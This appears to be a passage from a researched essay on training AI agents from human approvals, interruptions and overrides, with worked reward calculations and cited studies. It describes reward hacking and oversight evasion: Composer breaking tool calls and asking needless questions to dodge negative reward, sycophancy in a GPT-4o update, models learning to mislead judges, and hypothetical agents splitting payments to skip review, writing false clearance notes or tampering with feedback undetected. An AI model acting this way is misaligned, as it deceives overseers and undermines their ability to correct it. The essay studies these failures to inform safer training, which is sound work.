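Anthropic thinks new users rarely interrupt because they approve each action beforehand, while experienced users step in only when they see a need. The survey by Wu and colleagues gives this some support, since 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. Most mistakes also leave time to intervene, since Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible on the service through which other companies use its models.

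The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a less optimistic interpretation of the same figures, that experienced users grant agents much more freedom without intervening much more often. A rough calculation favours this interpretation. Suppose a turn contains five approval prompts and a new user rejects 3% of them. That user rejects something in about 14% of turns and also interrupts 5% of turns. If the same person later approves everything automatically and interrupts 9% of turns, the agent receives fewer objections than before.

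Fewer objections may be appropriate if the agent has improved or the user has learned to give clearer instructions. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The table also compares new users with people who stayed for many sessions, and those who stayed may have been more trusting from the start. Anthropic notes that manual approval was the default, so some of the change may come from users switching to the settings they prefer.

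People oversee a smaller share of agents' actions on complex tasks. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on the most complex. It suggests this may be because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and because complex tasks may come more often from experienced users.

Interrupting an agent also catches different problems from approving its actions. In the survey, the most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than the developer had asked (51%). Only 34% had stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A developer has minutes to interrupt a wrong approach, but a command that deletes a folder can finish before anyone has read it.

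Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more freedom compensated by being more careful in other ways. More freedom was associated with more approvals without close review in 48 of 77 comparisons. It was not associated with greater or lesser use of safeguards, such as restricting which files the agent could reach, in any of 110 comparisons. The survey didn't measure how often developers interrupted agents, so some may have compensated that way.

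As a training signal, an interruption has the same weaknesses as a human takeover from a robot, but unlike a routine approval click, it requires someone to have noticed a problem. Auto mode is now the default for Claude Code's terminal sessions, so a growing share of sessions will produce no human verdicts on individual actions, only interruptions and people's answers to the agent's questions.

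## What does training on careless approvals do to an agent?

Suppose a reviewer stops a share c of the bad actions an agent proposes (the catch rate) and a share f of the good ones (the false rejection rate). If each approval earns the agent a reward of +1 and each rejection −1, the average rewards are:

good action: (1 − f) − f = 1 − 2f

bad action: (1 − c) − c = 1 − 2c

The agent learns to prefer good actions from the difference, 2(c − f). This difference is 2 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for one who rejects at random, because c and f are then equal.

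The table uses the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, plus two invented ones (50% and 1%). It assumes that f is 3%, the share of permission requests that ordinary users reject. The last column gives the number of verdicts needed on each kind of action for the expected difference to be twice its standard error, and so probably not due to chance alone.

| Catch rate | Average reward, good action | Average reward, bad action | Difference | Verdicts needed on each kind |
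|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 5 |
| 17% (early in a session) | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 35 |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 52 |
| 5% (after 50 or more prompts) | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 766 |
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.98 | −0.04 | Training favours bad actions |

As the catch rate falls from 17% to 5%, the difference shrinks to a seventh and the number of verdicts needed rises about 22-fold.

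These numbers are only illustrations. The catch rates come from one kind of test, in which each person saw a single clearly dangerous command, and the 3% comes from different people doing their own work. Tiredness may also lower f, since someone who has stopped reading approves good and bad actions alike. If f fell to 1% after 50 prompts, the difference would be 0.08 instead of 0.04.

The catch rate can fall below the false rejection rate when the good and bad actions are of different types. T-Tech's operators, for example, often rejected acceptable messages to reword them. Suppose operators reject 40% of acceptable messages but catch only 30% of premature attempts to close a chat. If an approval scores 1 and a rejection scores −1, an acceptable message averages 0.2 and a premature closing averages 0.4, so the agent learns to close chats too early.

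A larger penalty for rejections doesn't make good and bad actions easier to tell apart, because it increases the random variation in rewards as much as it increases the difference between the average rewards for good and bad actions. It can still discourage bad proposals if the agent can propose nothing and earn 0, but only when reviewers catch enough bad proposals. With a penalty of 9, a bad action earns −0.36 on average when reviewers catch 13.6% of bad actions, but 0.50 when they catch 5%.

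### Testing the formula

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived the same condition for language models that learn from right-or-wrong verdicts. They tested it on a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python programs. Automatic tests judged each program, and the researchers flipped some of the verdicts at random to imitate less accurate checkers. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of new problems at the first attempt.

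| Wrong programs rejected (c) | Correct programs rejected (f) | c − f | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 80% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 40% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The fourth row is closest to a careless reviewer, who approves nearly everything. The model improved by 1.8 percentage points, compared with 8 points with perfect verdicts. The catch rate in that row, 30%, is still more than twice that of Anthropic's testers.

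Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that random errors only slow learning as long as c is greater than f, so more training should eventually make up for them. Their runs were too short to confirm this. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested the prediction on two smaller models by letting them make more attempts at each problem. The gap in accuracy persisted, and extra attempts helped less and less. The two studies also differ on which error is worse. Rad and colleagues found that approving wrong answers did more harm for the same c − f, but in the later experiments, accuracy fell faster when the checker rejected correct answers.

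Some models tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 4.8% to 72.0% even though the rewards were reversed for 40% of the questions. With correct rewards, it reached 75.9%. Another model collapsed when the rewards were reversed for 30%. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of this kind for checkers that judge agents' work. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

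### What the log contains

An approval log also contains far more good actions than bad ones. In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and the reviewer has the testers' catch rate and a false rejection rate of 3%.

| | Good actions | Bad actions | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 9,603 | 86 | 0.9% |
| Rejected | 297 | 14 | 4.4% |

An agent trained to imitate the approved actions learns to copy its own behaviour with almost all the errors left in. The rejections aren't much better as a training signal, because about 96% of them concern good actions. An agent that learns to avoid rejections will therefore mostly learn the reviewer's tastes.

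Giving rejections more weight because they are rare can make this worse. Under the rule that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO, each rejection in this log would count as much as 21 to 31 approvals, even though nearly all the rejections are mistaken.

The same reviewer's rejections would be more useful if the agent were worse. If 30% of the agent's proposals were bad, about 66% of the rejections would be of bad actions, but so would 28% of the approvals. An old log from a weak agent may therefore contain better examples of what to avoid than a new log from a strong one.

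Harmful actions also get through manual approval in real use. Anthropic had a model grade Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode. The share among all sessions is unknown and probably much lower.

### When the errors follow a pattern

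The average catch rate can hide large differences between kinds of bad action. Suppose half of an agent's bad actions are commands that delete folders, of which reviewers catch 25%, and the other half are harmful scripts with harmless-looking names, of which they catch 2%. With f at 3%, the difference is 0.44 for the deletions and −0.02 for the scripts, so training slightly favours the scripts over good actions. Judging only by the average catch rate of 13.5%, the agent would seem to be learning to avoid bad actions.

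In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors with errors of this kind. They trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a checker that accepted some wrong answers. Random errors mostly delayed learning. When the checker accepted any answer close to the correct one, it was passing nearly all the model's wrong answers by about step 50, and the model stopped improving.

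In other runs, the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for a correct checker. When it was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model began writing code with a made-up result instead of doing the arithmetic. The share of wrong answers accepted at the start didn't predict whether accuracy would level off or collapse.

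A human reviewer who is careless at random may do less harm than one who always approves the same kind of mistake. Gupta and Joshi note that when a trigger word worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it.

Mistaken approvals also follow the agent's own tendencies, because a reviewer can only approve actions the agent proposed. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a mathematics model on its own wrong answers. The model earned 149% more reward than when trained on correct answers, because it already tended to give the wrong ones. It also explored fewer alternatives. Its accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose, from 1.5% below normal when a tenth of the answers were wrong to 9.8% below when all of them were.

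Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of real human errors. They took 600 examples from a widely used collection of questions about databases, each paired with the query that should answer it, and found mistakes in 372. Models trained on the original examples were 5.7–12.1% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. These errors were in the reference answers and were far more common than mistaken approvals in the example log, so mistaken approvals may not reduce accuracy by the same amount.

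Collecting verdicts from more people removes random errors but not shared ones. If ten tired reviewers all approve the same script, their agreement makes the label look more reliable, even if they all missed the same fault. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) argues that stress or strain could shift many people's judgements in the same direction. It proposes ways to test for this but doesn't measure an effect.

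There is better evidence that human inconsistency isn't simply random. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) took two sets of ratings used to train chatbots and removed the people who contradicted themselves most. For 18.6% of the prompts, this changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful. Random errors alone would be unlikely to shift the results this much, although the people who remained may also have held different views from those removed.

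### Can weak review make an agent harder to review?

So far, the catch rate has been a fixed property of the reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which training lowers it further:

1. Tired reviewers approve actions without examining them.
2. The developer counts these approvals as successes and trains the agent on them.
3. The agent learns to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim.
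4. Reviewers examine this output even less closely, and the loop repeats.

This result can occur without anyone intending it, as long as output that is easy to approve earns more reward than output that makes the reviewer stop and think.

Besides Anthropic's tester study, *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) provides some evidence for the first step. It followed people as they reviewed code changes written by AI agents. Their approval rate was 14.5 percentage points higher in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. The changes didn't get smaller, and approval of changes written by humans fell over the same period. The rise followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, so better agents probably don't explain all of it. But reviewers may have learned to give agents more suitable tasks, and a higher approval rate doesn't show that they were missing more errors.

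Developers do train on approvals, as Cursor does with its Tab model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) provides the strongest evidence that this can make output harder to judge. Training a model on a reward that stood in for human judgement led people to approve more of its answers, even though the answers were no more correct. People's error rate in judging its programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, and they accepted more of the wrong ones. The effect was much smaller when the reward was based on the correct answers. The study tested older models giving separate answers, not agents asking for permission.

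Hossain and colleagues' test of approval screens indirectly supports the last step, since people approved more unsafe actions when the screen left out relevant facts. An agent that learned to leave such facts out of its summaries might have a similar effect, but in this test the researchers, not an agent, designed the screens.

The full loop is still a hypothesis, since nobody has followed an agent and its reviewers through several rounds of training. Other signals, such as failed tests or customer complaints, could interrupt it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether an agent's style changes as its reviewers show more signs of fatigue. Shorter and more confidently worded summaries late in long sessions, for example, would be a warning sign, but they wouldn't prove that training caused the change.

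### Errors in actions that nobody reviews

Actions that run without review get no verdict, which is an example of the selective labels problem. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan, and a hospital learns a test result only if a doctor orders the test. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists similar cases in child welfare, hiring, financial auditing and content moderation.

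Suppose a checker lets 9,000 of an agent's 10,000 actions through and sends the other 1,000 to a reviewer who makes no mistakes.

| | Actions | Wrong actions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 1,000 | 55 | 5.5% |
| Not reviewed | 9,000 | 45 | 0.5% |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% |

The error rate in the log is 5.5%, more than five times the true rate, and the log omits 45 of the 100 errors. Treating the unreviewed actions as approved doesn't help, because c and f are both zero in that part of the log, so good and bad actions earn the same reward.

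A model trained only on the reviewed cases has to extrapolate to the rest. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that nobody can check these predictions from the log, because the unreviewed cases have no labels. Methods that rely on a model's own estimate of its accuracy have the same weakness.

The unlabelled part is likely to grow beyond coding. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on several of its plans.

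### Repairing the record

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two conditions under which a team can correct for missing verdicts. The choice of which actions to review must depend only on recorded information and randomness, and every kind of action must have some chance of review. A checker with a fixed threshold breaks the second condition, because nobody reviews the actions that score above it. A programmer's standing permissions can break the first, because they may depend on things the programmer knows but the log doesn't show. This is hard to fix because an analyst can't adjust for a factor that nobody recorded, as *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains.

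Reviewing a random sample satisfies both conditions, but it is useful only if the reviewers are attentive. If a team reviews 450 of the 9,000 unreviewed actions, the sample will contain about two errors. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors and wrongly rejects 3% of good actions would reject about 13 good actions and probably miss both errors.

If the team knows c and f, it can try to correct for them. With q as the true share of bad actions, the expected rejection rate is cq + f(1 − q), so

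q = (rejection rate − f)/(c − f)

In the earlier log, the rejection rate was 3.106%, which gives the correct estimate of 1% when f is 3%. If the team believed f was 2.9%, it would estimate 1.9%, and if it believed f was 3.1%, it would estimate slightly less than zero. With a reviewer this careless, an error of 0.1 percentage points in f makes the estimate useless.

The same idea can correct the rewards. The team replaces +1 and −1 with values chosen so that good actions earn 1 on average and bad ones −1:

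approval: (c + f)/(c − f)

rejection: (c + f − 2)/(c − f)

| Catch rate (f = 3%) | Reward for an approval | Reward for a rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.07 | −1.23 |
| 13.6% | 1.57 | −17.3 |
| 5% | 4.00 | −96 |

These rewards are correct on average, but at a catch rate of 5%, a single mistaken rejection takes 96 points from a good action. The agent would need a very large number of verdicts for such errors to average out.

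Researchers have used corrections of this kind with automatic checkers. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) applies one to agents that operate a computer, where a model judges from images whether the task is complete. *Noise-corrected GRPO* estimates how often the rewards are wrong, then adjusts the training signal. Gupta and Joshi report gains of up to 6.7 percentage points on mathematics from this.

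These methods assume a single error rate for all good actions and a single rate for all bad ones. Zhu and Kang tested a correction on errors that depended on the question, and it did not consistently help, even with the true error rates. An approval log would have the same problem if reviewers caught bad folder deletions and bad scripts at different rates.

If some reviewers are much more careful than others, it can help to estimate c and f separately for each reviewer and weight their verdicts accordingly. Suppose 1% of actions are bad and two reviewers both have an f of 3%. An action rejected by a reviewer who catches 90% of bad actions has a 23% chance of being bad. If the reviewer catches 5%, the chance is 1.7%.

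Each person's catch rate is hard to measure. A reviewer who finds 3 of 20 planted errors could plausibly have a true rate from 3% to 38%, and the rate may fall during a session. Reviewers can also share a blind spot. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a method that combines experts' consistent decisions with observed outcomes. The method did best in every simulation except those where the experts shared a bias, a condition under which it is known to fail.

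Later outcomes, such as a returned payment or a customer's second complaint, can reveal a bad action even if the reviewer wasn't paying attention. A careless reviewer even leaves more of these outcomes to learn from, since 86 of 100 bad actions in the example go ahead, compared with 10 if the reviewer catches 90%. But the harm happens before the agent can learn from it. Outcomes also arrive late, may have other causes, and don't reveal errors that nobody notices, such as leaking a file.

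The most reliable fix is to recheck the labels carefully. In Zhu and Kang's database experiment, one researcher corrected each example and another verified the correction. In an approval log, rechecking rejections finds far more mistakes per label than rechecking approvals. In the earlier example, checking all 311 rejections would find the 297 mistaken ones, but checking 1,000 approvals would find only about nine bad actions.

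A team may be able to mix a smaller amount of careful review into training. Gupta and Joshi describe a test by Egashira and colleagues in which a perfect checker replaced the faulty one on some training steps. Using the perfect checker on every tenth step was enough to turn a lasting plateau into a delay. Preventing a collapse required using it on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger word.

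## Can an agent learn to win approval or avoid overrides without doing better work?

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. When the reward comes from people's responses, an agent can hack it by getting bad work approved or by keeping its work from being judged. Composer, the coding agent in the Cursor editor, learned two ways to avoid being judged.

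Composer edits files and runs commands for programmers. Such agents mostly learn in simulated projects, but a programmer is much harder to simulate than a computer, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor therefore also trains Composer on real users' responses, in the same kind of loop as Tab. Each round turns billions of tokens from users' sessions into rewards. Before releasing the new version, Cursor tests whether it has become worse at anything important. A round takes about five hours, so nearly all the data comes from the version being trained. The rewards are noisy, so each update needs a large batch of them.

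Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. With the improved version, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and the measures are imperfect. For example, an edit may stay in the code only because nobody has looked at it since.

### Broken tool calls and needless questions

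Composer reads files and runs commands by making tool calls, which are short instructions in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward.

Suppose a successful attempt earns 1 and a failed one earns −1. With a 30% chance of success, an honest attempt earns −0.4 on average, while a broken call that is discarded in effect earns 0. Breaking the call therefore earns more whenever the chance of success is below 50%. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures. If a broken call also earns −1, an honest attempt is better whenever it has any chance of success.

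In the other hack, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. This was harder to fix, because a good agent does ask when a request is ambiguous. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it couldn't lose anything for code it didn't write. Under this reward, asking another question never became worse than making an edit, and the share of responses containing edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward until the rate stabilised.

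Jackson and colleagues don't give the new formula. One possible fix is a small penalty for each question. In the example above, a penalty of 0.3 would make asking a question better than editing only when the edit's chance of success was below 35%.

Both hacks relied on an outcome that earned zero reward. Cursor Tab is designed to earn 0 when it shows no suggestion, which does no harm because the programmer keeps typing. But if an agent does nothing when asked to fix a bug, the user is still left without a fix.

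Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, but people trying to get work done will object, so each attempted hack becomes a kind of bug report. This is plausible for needless questions, which are annoying and easy to count, but less so for a security hole in an edit the user accepted, because nobody is annoyed until much later. The argument also assumes that the reward captures what users want, which is in doubt.

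### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Users can like a change that makes a model worse, as OpenAI found in April 2025. The company updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, and began withdrawing the update on April 28. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Researchers call this tendency to please sycophancy.

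According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. As an invented example, suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering one 0.5 higher. If the ratings have weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the frank answer leads by 0.2(1 − w) − 0.5w. The flattering answer scores higher overall once w exceeds about 29%, even though neither reward has changed.

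Before release, the update did well in automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead based on the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. Wider use exposed the problem within about three days, which partly supports Cursor's argument, but the ratings and the trial had both been misleading.

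Ratings of single messages are a poor way to detect sycophancy, because each flattering reply may be pleasant and the harm comes from a pattern over many conversations. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

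The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the effect of the ratings alone is unknown. Giving a chat reply a thumbs-up is also a different judgement from allowing an agent to send a payment. But approvals could create a similar pressure if reviewers prefer agents that agree with them. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that each round of human input pushes an agent towards agreement, in which case more oversight could make sycophancy worse. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines how a bias in people's preferences can pass into the reward and then into the model's behaviour.

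### Do models learn to mislead their judges?

More worryingly, training on approval may make wrong work harder to recognise. The best-known evidence is an experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, where training on stand-ins for human judgement raised people's approval of the work but not its correctness. One task was answering questions about long stories, using either a reward model built for that task or a general one built from chatbot users' preferences. The other was writing programs.

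| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The human judges wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, and the programming reward imitated this by checking whether the model's program passed the two simplest tests in a standard collection. The model learned to write faulty programs that also passed the judges' own tests. Its programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the judges relied on their tests even more. They spent slightly longer on each program than before (558 seconds compared with 540), so carelessness doesn't explain the extra mistakes. On the stories, the trained model made up more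 convincing evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong answers.

A later re-examination by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, has considerably weakened this evidence. They found that the original code cut the stories off so early that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable, as judged by another language model. The model in training therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly. The reward model didn't receive the story at all, so it could only reward persuasive arguments. When they reran the original set-up, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

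They then repeated the story experiment with the general reward, a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose.

Chandna and colleagues reran only this setting and did not repeat the study with human judges. In the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited answer length, which may have encouraged dense programs, but nobody has tested how much this mattered. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they object that the experiment provides little evidence of how strong the effect is in a normal set-up.

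An approval step can have a similar flaw. A reviewer who sees an agent's summary of an invoice but not the invoice is in much the same position as the reward model that had no access to the story. Training on that reviewer's approvals can reward the agent only for how convincing its summary is.

### When avoiding the reviewer pays

An agent that loses reward for being overridden can cheat by keeping the reviewer from seeing its action, as well as by swaying the reviewer's verdict with flattery or persuasion.

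Suppose a bank's agent gets a reward of 1 for each completed payment. It can ask a reviewer to approve the payment, or it can split the payment into two parts that are each small enough to skip review. Splitting takes extra work, which reduces the reward by 0.2. The reviewer overrides 10% of requests, and for each overridden request the agent gets a penalty of b instead of the reward. The average reward is then 0.9 − 0.1b for asking and 0.8 for splitting.

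| Penalty for an override | Ask, 10% overridden | Ask, 2% overridden | Split the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 10 | −0.10 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The agent does best by asking when there is no penalty, and by splitting with any penalty above 1. A team that raised the penalty to make the agent more careful could instead train it to avoid review.

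The penalty can also lead the agent to do better work, as intended. If the agent improves until reviewers override only 2% of its requests, asking remains the better choice up to a penalty of 9. Whether it learns to improve its work or to stop asking depends partly on which is easier to find by trial and error. Better work may not be enough when overrides reflect the reviewer's taste. At T-Tech, more than a third of rejections were of acceptable suggestions, which an agent can't avoid by making fewer mistakes.

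An agent can learn to win approval or avoid overrides without understanding that a reviewer exists. The simulated robot learned to avoid takeovers without opening the cabinet because its reward fell when people stepped in. The Atari bird found a corner where its checker failed to block it, and waited there.

### Training an agent to ignore interruptions

One response is to stop overrides from affecting what the agent learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Carrying matters more, but it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in. This lowers the average reward for carrying to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors. The interruptions have distorted a reward that the designers had set correctly.

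Orseau and Armstrong want the robot to learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, as though it had decided to go back inside. Whether this solves the problem depends on how the robot updates its estimates. Two standard methods differ only in the last term:

Q-learning: value of an action ← reward + γ · (value of the best next action)

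Sarsa: value of an action ← reward + γ · (value of the next action actually taken)

Suppose each trip is a separate task and γ is 0.9. Going outside earns 0 immediately. The best next action is to carry a box, which earns 1, so Q-learning values the trip at 0.9. Sarsa also counts the half of trips on which the person makes the robot return with nothing, so it values the trip at 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. A Sarsa robot therefore prefers sorting, at 0.6, while a Q-learning robot still goes outside. A small change fixes Sarsa if its update uses the action the robot would have chosen instead of the one the person imposed.

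The proofs require the system to ignore some interruptions at first, because if it obeyed every one, the robot might never explore some situations enough to learn about them. In one version, the system obeys a share 1 − 1/√n of interruptions, where n is the number of times the robot has been in that situation. That is 90% after 100 visits and 99% after 10,000. A warehouse could perhaps accept this, but a bank could hardly let one in ten rejected payments go through.

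Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether methods that adjust a policy directly can easily gain the same property. Cursor uses one such method, policy gradients, for Tab.

### Why an uncertain agent gains from being stopped

An agent can reasonably ignore interruptions caused by rain, but an operator who stops a wrong payment is telling the agent something about the payment. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that treats an override as information. The agent aims only to benefit a person but is unsure what would do so. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to decide.

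Suppose the agent believes a payment has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the bank and a 20% chance of costing it 20. Acting immediately is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the reviewer approves good payments and stops bad ones, proposing the payment is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. The agent gains 4 by letting the reviewer stop it, because it expects the reviewer to do so only when the payment would do harm.

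This depends on the agent being uncertain and the reviewer being competent. An agent that is sure the payment is good gains nothing by asking, and does worse by asking if the reviewer might wrongly refuse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. The table applies the catch rates from Anthropic's tester study to the payment example, again assuming that reviewers wrongly reject 3% of good actions.

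| Reviewer | Catch rate | Value of asking | Gain over acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 8.00 | 4.00 |
| All testers | 13.6% | 4.30 | 0.30 |
| After 50 or more prompts | 5% | 3.96 | −0.04 |

Routine approval can therefore make the log uninformative and also remove the agent's reason to ask. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reworks the model and repeats the warning that an agent has less reason to defer if it is too certain of what people want and knows they are irrational.

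The agent must also believe that the reviewer's decision depends on the payment's value. If it treats approval as random, with a probability of 80%, asking is worth only 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, and the agent does better by acting alone.

### The conflict with an override penalty

In the off-switch game, being stopped earns 0, which is better than the loss of 20 it prevents. But if training subtracts a penalty of b for each override, asking a perfect reviewer is worth 8 − 0.2b, so the agent does better acting alone when b is above 20. With the testers' average catch rate, the gain from asking is so small that a penalty of about 6 cancels it.

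Safe interruptibility removes the agent's incentive to avoid the reviewer, but the agent then learns nothing from the reviewer's judgement. Penalizing overrides lets the agent learn from them, though it may also teach the agent to avoid review. The off-switch game has neither problem, but it assumes an agent that already wants what the person wants and accurately estimates its own uncertainty. Adding a penalty to ordinary reinforcement learning is not enough to produce such an agent.

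Training the agent to imitate the reviewer's replacement avoids much of the conflict, because it teaches the agent what to do without penalizing it for being reviewed. A team that also wants a penalty can attach it to the mistake rather than the review. If an audit later finds the same mistake in a payment that went through without approval, the penalty should be the same.

This works only if audits find enough of the mistakes. Suppose every override in the payments example corrects a real mistake, split payments contain mistakes equally often, and the penalty is 5. Asking then earns 0.40, and splitting earns 0.8 − 0.6d, where d is the share of mistakes that audits find and penalize in full. Splitting earns less than asking only when that share is more than two-thirds.

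### Decoupled approval

An agent may also be able to influence the verdict itself. Suppose it writes "a manager has cleared this case" in the shared notes, and the operator then approves whatever it did. Training on that approval would reinforce the false note. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, remove this incentive by asking about a different action from the one the agent takes:

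1. In each situation, the system draws two actions independently from the agent's policy.
2. The agent carries out one of them.
3. The reviewer gives a verdict on the other.
4. Training uses the verdict as the reward for the action the reviewer judged, not for the one the agent carried out.

Suppose the agent does honest work half the time and writes the false note the other half. Work deserves a verdict of 1, while the note deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next verdict. In ordinary training, work earns 1 and the note earns 10. With decoupled approval, the agent has written the note half the time whichever action the reviewer is asked about, so the note adds an average of 5 to the verdicts on both actions. Work then averages 6 and the note 5, so training favours work.

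Uesato and colleagues tested this in a 3D game in which the agent collects apples. The game stored each piece of feedback as the distance between two blocks, and the agent could push the blocks. The methods in the table are all versions of reinforcement learning.

| Feedback used in training | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
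| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row gained nothing from moving the blocks, so its 6% was presumably accidental. Decoupled approval matched that figure, but most of the improvement had already come from replacing ordinary rewards with approval and training only on the immediate verdict. An agent trained this way moved the blocks if it passed them on its way to the apples, but had no reason to go looking for them.

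The tampering detector caught all tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. But an agent that did train against it learned to nudge each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The approver in these experiments was a trained network that gave verdicts over roughly 100 million steps. A person could give far fewer verdicts and would find them harder, because judging an action that nobody carries out means imagining what it would have led to. The method also assumes that tampering raises all verdicts equally. If the false note said "refunds are cleared", it would raise only verdicts on refunds, and a persuasive explanation attached to a single proposal would raise only the verdict on that proposal. In both cases the protection would be incomplete.

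A normal approval gate provides part of this protection, because the reviewer answers before the action can affect anything. Decoupling is more useful when the response comes after the action, as with Composer.

### MONA

Some hacks take several steps, none of which looks wrong by itself. Suppose the bank's agent records early in a case that the customer has passed an identity check, and a reviewer later approves a refund because of that record. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the agent for making the record as well as for the refund, so the agent learns to create such records whether or not they are true.

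Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, prevent this by not passing rewards back. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary training, the agent learns to choose the action y in situation x that maximises

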